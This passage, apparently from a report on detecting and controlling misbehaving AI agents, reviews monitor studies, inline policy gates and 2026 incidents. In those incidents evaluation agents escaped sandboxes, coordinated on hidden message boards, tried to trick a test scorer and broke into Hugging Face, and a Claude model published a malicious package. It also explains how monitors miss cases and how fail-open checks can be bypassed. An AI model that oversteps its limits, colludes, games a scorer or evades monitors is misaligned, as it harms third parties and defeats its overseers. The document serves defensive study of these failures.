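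The absence of top-level alerts could mean that few cases warranted one or that the monitor missed them, and the published counts don't show which is more likely. If the monitor catches half of all such cases, it would have only a 3% chance of missing five out of five (0.5 to the fifth power), so the absence of alerts would suggest that there were very few. But if it catches one in a hundred, there could have been 100 cases and still a 37% chance of no alerts.

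The 1,000 moderate alerts are also hard to interpret, because many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. Without knowing how many, an outsider can't work out how often the agents misbehaved in ordinary use. The figures predate the July break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also tested its monitor on an exercise in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and the monitor got a perfect score. The company says the exercise was easier than real deployments in several respects. Tests like this can still measure how often a monitor misses harmful runs, because the testers know which runs are harmful.

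By October, OpenAI had added more layers of monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. These are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before people respond. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes automated offline monitoring of the company's internal use of its models.

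The 30-minute limit in OpenAI's March system starts when an interaction ends. If an agent did something harmful in the first hour of a six-hour run, the alert might not arrive until more than five hours later. OpenAI said faster reviews would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before actions run.

### The Purdue study of selective audits

Having a model check every action before it runs would be expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) at Purdue University tested a cheaper arrangement that puts a gate of fixed rules in front of the monitor model. When the agent's next action matches a rule, the system holds the action until the model has audited it.

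Some of the gate's rules check only the pending action, for example whether a shell command matches a certain pattern. Others also check what came before it. A sequence rule might match when an agent has read sensitive data and is about to send something outside the company.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives the task, a description of the rules that matched, and the agent's most recent records from the three surfaces that AgentTrace covers. The system passes on the agent's commands, messages and reasoning in full, but shortens ordinary tool output such as web pages. The auditor returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, and cites the records that support it. The system flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the action, shuts down the agent and keeps the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

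The researchers didn't write the final rules by hand. They started with generic audit instructions and one rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, now in the role of optimiser, studied examples of missed harmful runs and wrongly flagged harmless ones, and proposed new rules and instructions. The system accepted a revision only if it improved this score:

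```
J = TPR − FPR − λC/C₀

TPR   share of harmful runs flagged
FPR   share of harmless runs flagged
C     average audit cost, in tokens per run
C₀    the same cost for the starting gate
λ     weight given to cost, here 0.1
```

On the 80 tuning runs, the starting gate flagged 47.5% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones, so J was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the rates were 95% and 7.5%, and token use had fallen from 34.3k per run to 15.7k, which raised J to 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3, or about 0.829.

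Token use has little influence on this score. With λ at 0.1, halving the starting gate's token use would improve the score only as much as raising detection by five percentage points. The score also gives equal weight to the two error rates. That suits a data set with similar numbers of harmful and harmless runs, but a company whose runs are nearly all harmless would want to penalise false positives more heavily.

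The test data came from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of 356 workplace tasks. Agents use a shell, files, a browser and a chat program, and simulated colleagues sometimes press them to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They kept only runs for which a check of the final result and a model judge gave the same verdict, either that the run was safe or that the agent had completed an unsafe action. The final test used 149 runs, 81 of them harmful, on tasks withheld from the optimiser.

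| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47.8k |
| Starting gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34.0k |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14.6k |

The tuned gate caught 59 of the 81 harmful runs, while the full audit caught 66 but used more than three times as many tokens. The tuned gate also flagged four harmless runs, compared with eight for the full audit. The starting gate audited almost three times as many actions as the tuned gate but caught only half as many harmful runs, so better audit instructions probably account for much of the improvement.

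The table makes the false-positive rate look more certain than it is. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the tuned gate caught 78% of the harmful runs but also flagged eight of only 33 harmless ones (24.2%), twice the starting gate's rate. It flagged five of those eight only because suspicious verdicts accumulated. Across the validation and test sets, the tuned gate flagged 12 of 101 harmless runs. A company planning to use a similar system should probably expect a rate closer to 12% than to 5.9%, and should test it on its own agents.

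The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate didn't select the action that mattered: a library upgrade, a call to a Python interface that wasn't on its keyword list, a final report and two browser clicks. The recordings identified the clicks by element number, so the gate couldn't distinguish a "Cancel" button from a "Delete" button. Better trace data would fix this. In the other five runs, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently or gave too few "suspicious" verdicts.

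The detection rates also depend on the researchers' choice to count refusals as detections. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes rejected an audit request because the trace contained harmful material. One task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds, and its audit went through only once the researchers removed that word. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 came only from a refusal. Without detections of this kind, the gate's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. Stopping an agent when the auditor refuses to answer makes sense, but the analyst then gets an alert with no explanation.

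The researchers replayed finished runs, so they didn't show what happens when the system stops a live agent halfway through a job. They measured tokens but not delay, and delay would matter to a customer waiting for a reply. The recordings also came from models much weaker than current agents, and current agents may misbehave in less obvious ways.

Zhang and colleagues also replayed traces from two multi-agent simulations of their own. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to get a second agent to destroy a data store by presenting it as routine maintenance. Each simulation had ten attacks and ten harmless runs. Both the full audit and the gated version flagged every attack at the harmful step and produced no false positives. The gate reduced token use by 82% in the first simulation and 86% in the second. But none of the harmless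 runs included legitimate sensitive operations, such as an administrator deleting an old data store, which would be much harder to distinguish from an attack.

### Missed cases and false alarms

AutoMonitor-Bench compares 22 models as monitors on 3,010 examples. Each bad answer is paired with a harmless answer to the same request, so a monitor can't score well by flagging certain topics. Yang and colleagues measured each monitor's miss rate, the share of bad answers it passed, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers it flagged.

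Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates. The correlation was −0.54, which is moderate, and some models did better than others on both measures. Changing the prompt often moved a model along the same trade-off. The team compared a prompt that asked only for yes or no with one that also required quoted evidence:

| Monitor model | Missed, yes/no prompt | Missed, evidence prompt | False alarms, yes/no prompt | False alarms, evidence prompt |
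|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

The evidence prompt reduced misses for all four models but increased false alarms for three of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model told to find quotations may read too much into text that merely looks incriminating. Analysts need the quotations, so a company could use a yes/no prompt first and request evidence only for flagged runs, but it would have to test whether that helps.

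Monitors were best at catching open violations of safety rules or permissions. They missed more cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer, perhaps because the influence was spread through the text. Specification gaming, the kind of shortcut the gym assistant took, fell in between.

Extra training helped with familiar problems but not reliably with new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on that problem fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. When they trained it on their full set of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of specification gaming in code. A monitor that catches every incident of a known type could therefore be worse than an untrained one at recognising a new type.

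The benchmark's exact rates are a poor guide to how well current monitors perform. Yang and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models, all from January 2026 or earlier, and many of the examples are single answers rather than long agent runs. The trade-off will probably outlast the exact rates, but it isn't fixed, since Qwen3-14B improved on both measures with the evidence prompt.

Adding a different kind of detector may help more than rewording the prompt. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a model judge with a statistical monitor that looks for unusual patterns in an agent's steps and tool results. The judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of cases of corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context but did poorly on goal drift. Collecting the monitor's data took a median of less than a millisecond per step,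 so a company could run it on every step and use the model judge only to check whether the work still fits the task.

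## The view that risky actions should be checked before they run

Agents have already deleted production databases and emptied users' inboxes, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues note in *Sapien* (2026). A deletion takes seconds, so a review that happens up to 30 minutes after an interaction ends, as OpenAI's does, would come too late to save the data. Supporters of inline checks want to hold each risky action until a program or person decides whether it may run.

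Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company. During a long session, its model Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but an alert after the commands ran would have been much less useful.

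Most actions don't need to wait for a check. An account lookup leaves nothing to undo, and a company can sometimes recover a refund. Inline checks make the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, paying money or sending a message outside the company.

### One refund request and its three possible outcomes

A policy decision point is a central component that checks each tool call against an organisation's rules. *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon Web Services, sets one up for refunds. The agent's calls go to a gateway, which permits refunds under $1,000. The gateway blocks anything that no policy permits and logs every decision.

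That example has no option to ask a person, and its limit would have let the $640 refund through. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with three outcomes: allow, deny or prompt a person. The retailer could use these rules, which the check reads from the top until one matches:

```
1. account differs from the task record       -> refuse
2. amount is within the task's limit          -> allow
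3. amount is above the limit, up to 200.00    -> ask a person
4. anything else                              -> refuse
```

When support-agent-07 requests $640 for account A-77120, the harness holds the call and passes it to the check. The check looks up task t-90412, which allows one refund of up to $84 to account A-20417. Rule 1 matches, so the payment system never receives the request. If the agent had requested $84 for the right account, the refund would have gone through, while a request for $120 would have gone to a person. The log would keep a different record in each case:

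```
ALLOWED   process_refund  A-20417  84.00
          14:07:20  decision: allow (rule 2)
          14:07:20  started
          14:07:21  completed

ASKED     process_refund  A-20417  120.00
          14:07:20  decision: prompt (rule 3)
          14:09:02  approved by l.haddad
          14:09:02  started
          14:09:03  completed

REFUSED   process_refund  A-77120  640.00
          14:07:20  decision: deny (rule 1)
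          14:07:20  cancelled
```

Jin and colleagues require a decision record for every attempted call, and start and end records for every call that runs. A refused call has no start record, so a refused refund won't be counted in the day's total. If the person in the second case had said no, that record would also have ended in "cancelled". Agentao also tells the model that its call was refused and that it shouldn't try to get the same result another way.

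An approval should cover only the exact call that the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the call's arguments and repeats the check if the arguments change. Otherwise an agent could get approval for $120 and then request $1,200.

When a job runs overnight, there may be nobody to ask for approval. For unattended runs, Jin and colleagues have the organisation decide in advance which tools are available. A run that can't finish within those limits reports a failure.

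The facts used to decide whether an action may run also need to come from somewhere other than the agent. In one of Agentao's examples, a support agent may send a reply without review if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number, so a model that has followed a hidden instruction could supply 0.99. Jin and colleagues illustrate Agentao with case studies but don't measure how well it works.

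### Rules about one call and rules about a sequence

A fixed rule, such as the $1,000 limit, can be applied to each call separately. Sequence rules, like those in the Purdue study's gate, also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a rule in *ToolGuardian* (2026) blocks an agent from updating a GitHub project page if it has already read database records, although either action is allowed without the other.

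Somebody has to write these rules, which is difficult for a general assistant whose next task could be almost anything. Sending money is right if the user asked for a refund and theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. Sapien, a system from Google, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. In simplified form, the policy would be:

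```
first   list_transactions
then    send_money
          to:      a sender in last week's transactions
          amount:  the amount that person sent
```

The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a hidden instruction in an email can't reach it. Sapien then tracks the agent's progress through the permitted sequence and blocks any call that doesn't fit. It notifies the agent, which can try something else.

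Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. On Toolathlon, that was about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools ruled out. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. However, a vague request produces a loose policy, and if a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the policy will permit the deletion.

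Human approval is useful where nobody can write a rule in advance. A rule about the order of actions can also require it. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule that an irreversible action on an object needs earlier approval for that same object. Runtime verification means checking a program's behaviour against a precise specification while it runs.

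### An incident-response agent with timing rules

An old approval may no longer be valid. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, applies timing rules to an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint to which the system can return, applies a fix and sends a report outside the organisation. The main rule for fixes, in words, is:

*The agent may apply a fix only if it received approval within the last six steps and saved a checkpoint within the last three.*

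A step is a tool call that either is waiting for a decision or has finished successfully. If approval arrives at step 10 and the agent requests the fix at step 17, the approval is seven steps old, so the check blocks the fix. The agent can get a new approval and try again. Ferrando chose the numbers six and three for illustration, so a real team would have to set its own.

The count of steps since an approval includes only the events that reach the check. If someone filters out diagnostic calls to save effort, the count is too low and a stale approval looks recent.

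Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, consults two monitors before the agent acts. One applies the timing rule and refuses reports labelled "secret". The other reads the report's text and destination. In a scripted test with 34 tool requests, six were unsafe. All six ran without monitors, and two ran with either monitor alone. With both monitors, no unsafe requests ran and all 28 safe ones did. In one case, the script had wrongly labelled a secret report as safe. The timing monitor accepted the label, but the other monitor found the secret in the text.

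A further test shows that the check depends on complete records. The agent had approval to report on one incident and tried to report on another. The check blocked the report, but allowed it when Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the check's records. When the check received only the reporting tool's events, those events contained no evidence of any approval, so it blocked two legitimate reports.

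These small tests used constructed requests, so they don't show how often the monitors would stop a live agent. Ferrando also proves a more general result, that a gate prevents every action that breaks a rule if four conditions hold:

- Every action passes through the gate.
- The gate finishes with one action before it considers the next.
- It refuses every request that would break the rule.
- A refusal, or a failure of the check, actually stops the action.

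The proof is short. Before the agent acts, it has broken no rule, and each action the gate allows keeps it that way.

The proof's conditions are harder to meet than they look. Toyoda and colleagues found that five of the 15 paths they examined from decision to effect bypassed every control except the one in the kernel. The second condition can fail too. If the retailer allows one refund per complaint and the agent sends two requests at once, each check may find no earlier refund and approve the payment.

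### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Companies can connect Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building custom agents, to an outside system that checks tool calls. Microsoft (2026) argued in January for such checks as a defence against misuse that stays within an agent's permissions. These details come from Microsoft and another vendor, and Microsoft labelled the main set-up guide as preview documentation.

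Before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio sends the checker the user's recent prompt, the chat history, earlier tool outputs, the proposed call and the agent's reason for choosing it. The checker can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent's proposed email also BCCs "hacker@evil.com". The checker tells Copilot Studio to block the call and gives the address as the reason.

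If Defender blocks a call, the user receives a notice. The SOC also gets an alert, but only if the company has connected Defender to Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. Defender still blocks suspicious calls without that connection.

The checker has one second to answer. According to the developers' guide, if it takes longer, the agent runs the tool as if the checker had allowed it. The set-up guide is less clear. It describes a setting for errors and late answers that lets the agent continue by default, but an administrator can change it to block. A note further down the same page says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a competing checker, says that Copilot Studio follows the administrator's setting. A company that relies on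 the block setting should test it with a checker set to answer late.

The inspection has other gaps. Copilot Studio skips it for "classic" agents, which don't use a language model to choose their tools. CrowdStrike says its checker can't scan a tool's output, because Copilot Studio calls the checker only before the tool runs. The checker can also only allow or block an action, so it can't remove the bad address and let the rest of the email through.

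### When the check doesn't answer

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the checker gives no usable answer, and fails closed if the action stops. Copilot Studio fails open by default. This keeps agents working when the checker breaks down, but an attacker who can slow the checker down may be able to get past it. Failing closed removes that opportunity, but an outage at the checker then stops every action that needs a check.

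Hossain and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of failing closed. Their monitor tracks which files an agent used to make other files. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so only the report's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the gate blocks the action in the last two cases.

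With the gate on, malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When the researchers withheld some of the monitor's records, it returned "unknown" more often and the agents completed 76.7% of harmless runs, compared with about 83% for the weaker agent when the records were complete.

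A company can make different choices for different actions. The retailer could fail open for account lookups and closed for refunds. It could also send the "unknown" cases to a person, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, with a note of what evidence is missing. Copilot Studio's setting applies to a whole environment, so a company might create a separate environment for agents that can move money.

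### When people approve almost everything

Asking a person to decide uncertain cases works badly if they are asked a hundred times a day. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to look more closely at those.

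Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default. But independent research also finds that people often approve requests without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or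 all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the risks may not help much.

Some requests also show too little for the user to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. In 105 of the 290 reports it examined, user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do, with a few reports having both problems.

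Approval requests that give more context can help people refuse unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 960 actions, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary request, they approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When the request also showed the user's original instruction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action, they approved 24.2%. With a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5%, but the groups were too small to be sure that the expanded request worked better than the log.

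The better display raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, so a hundred requests a day would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Volunteers who expect half of the requests to be bad are probably also more alert than a manager who sees one bad request a month. Human approval therefore seems best saved for a few actions with serious consequences.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. A monitor model, called the classifier, decides whether most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, can run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision and hidden instructions in a web page can't reach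 it.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is to block the action, it checks the same evidence again with written reasoning. The first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. The second stage reduced that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed a dangerous action, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

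In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because many of them were file edits that the classifier never checks. Auto mode is probably better than a tired person at stopping obviously dangerous commands, but it is not a substitute for careful review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

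### Harm within the rules, and the cost of refusals

Even a gate that works perfectly will allow harm that its rules don't cover. The $84 refund to account A-31902, which the agent paid because the complaint contained an instruction to skip the delivery check, would pass all four of the retailer's rules. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked.

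More rules would catch more of these cases but would also stop more useful work. Even if auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless calls, an agent that makes 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Auto mode therefore lets the agent look for a safer route after a refusal. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

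Companies can also test rules before enforcing them. Like Defender, AWS's policy engine has a mode that records problems without blocking calls. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* recommends this mode for tuning. Risky actions still run in this mode, so it suits a test system better than live payments.

Supporters of inline checks can also reply that refusals are useful evidence. Microsoft advises administrators to use the logs of inspected calls to track attempted breaches and find vulnerable agents. A refused payment of $640 to a stranger's account suggests that something has gone wrong with the agent, and the SOC learns of it before any money moves. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, so an analyst should also check whether a smaller payment to the same account went through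 a minute later.

This works only if someone records the refusals and reads the records. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. At the retailer, an analyst could use the refusal record to find the ticket that support-agent-07 had read. The analyst could then search the other open tickets for account A-77120 and remove any that contained the same instruction before another agent read them.

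## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked an AI agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through a flaw in an internal server, and OpenAI reports no alert from the block. Two days later, agents from the same series of tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in dates many events to the minute, so readers can work out which sensors detected the agents, who found out and how long people took to act.

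The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. They could still reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Most of the harmful activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

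### Early signs, from 12 May to 6 July

The first message appeared on 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. OpenAI reports no alert at this stage. The agents already shared a login that let them write to the server, so a log would have shown an authorised account saving a file, but not which agent had done it.

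By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say how the team noticed, whom it told or whether anyone acted. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board.

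On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited a different flaw to gain administrator rights on the server and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI reports no alert on the new accounts. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find out which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

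OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. A port sweep is fairly normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. But the message board wasn't part of the test. A written rule against communication between runs would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call.

The agents overloaded the server, and it went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, and while responders were restoring the server they found an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands. They opened a security incident and took the server offline the same day. By the end of 6 July they had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Responders found the intrusion only because of the outage, so agents that put less load on the server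 might have kept their access for longer.

These repairs addressed the server more than the agents' behaviour. On 6 July, the rebuilt server refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the public internet again. The refusals came about 35 hours earlier, so an alert on them could have warned OpenAI that agents were still trying to get out.

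### Five days without an alert at OpenAI

OpenAI later let three outside researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 seem mainly to have been trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

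OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent that has worked for hours on a task no model has ever solved is therefore worth watching closely.

The researchers' counts are estimates. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say the report leaves out nothing important to their conclusions except where they note an omission.

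OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert from its own systems between 5 July and 19 July. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in public data. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face production machine to reveal secret configuration data, and at 16:07 they ran their own command on a production machine there. Within 13 hours of first running code at Hugging Face, they had administrator-level access across several clusters.

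### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company already used language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records. It identified the intrusion by correlating several of these signals. The company then closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

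The disclosure dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July at the earliest. The agents first got in on the Saturday before. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces a passage from the company's later timeline that puts their time inside at roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that paging was slower before, at least at weekends.

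Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack by sending the attackers' commands to commercial models hosted by other companies. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company. A SOC that plans to use a model in an investigation should test it on attack data beforehand.

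The later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Willison (2026) explains that the agent had used this sandbox, which belonged to an outside provider, as a base for the attack. Much of the best evidence therefore came from logs that the attacker had left behind, and victims of future attacks may not find such logs.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

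OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

The alert that eventually led OpenAI to its own agents came two days later. A security monitoring tool noticed unusual identity-related calls from roles connected with the package server. Agents in later test runs were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they carried on while responders investigated:

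```
12:03  tool raises an alert on identity-related calls
14:43  agents have read 956 stored secrets
15:59  agents gain full control of a host machine
16:48  an agent creates an administrator account
17:37  responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs
00:55  responders delete the account (20 July)

All times UTC
```

The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the agents might have been able to interfere with the tool that had just detected them, even though an outside sensor is supposed to be beyond the agent's reach.

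In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

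Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. It did not know who had attacked it until it compared records with OpenAI, which knew that its agents had misbehaved but had not identified the victim. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

### What OpenAI says its monitor would have caught

OpenAI already had a monitor model for its internal coding agents, but had focused its monitoring work on coding rather than on research workloads such as ExploitGym. Its current monitor reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The company now says that if this monitor had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

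This is OpenAI's own counterfactual, and the company gives no false-positive rate. It also concerns the current monitor, which OpenAI expanded after learning what the agents had done. The claim is still plausible because the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But a page would only have reached the security team, and two weeks earlier the on-call staff had investigated a similar message board and let the run continue.

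OpenAI has also changed what should happen after an alert. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people it pages can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

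The rule about pausing may matter more than the faster notification. On 27 June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was a false alarm to let the run continue, but the alert was real. On 19 July, the two 30-minute limits would have required a pause by 13:03, well before 14:43, when the agents had read the secrets. However, the limits apply only after a monitor flags the activity, so they don't help with activity the monitor misses.

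OpenAI also plans a common baseline of identity, network and administrative logging across its research systems, more sensors on host machines, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. A new escalation framework will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, so security leaders should be more likely to hear about it when a team notices a message board.

### Anthropic's security tests

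OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests for similar cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, including the one from the January incident, which Anthropic found only while collecting material for METR.

In all four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

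The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alert. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

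Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But the offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

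These are also tests that a company ran on its own products after the event. The missed incident is the most useful result, because OpenAI's counterfactual depends on a similar kind of monitor. Reading an agent's reasoning works well when the agent describes a plan that is plainly out of bounds, but it can work badly when the agent has found an innocent explanation for what it is doing. A network record would have shown a connection to the real PyPI regardless of what Claude had written.

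### The false police tip

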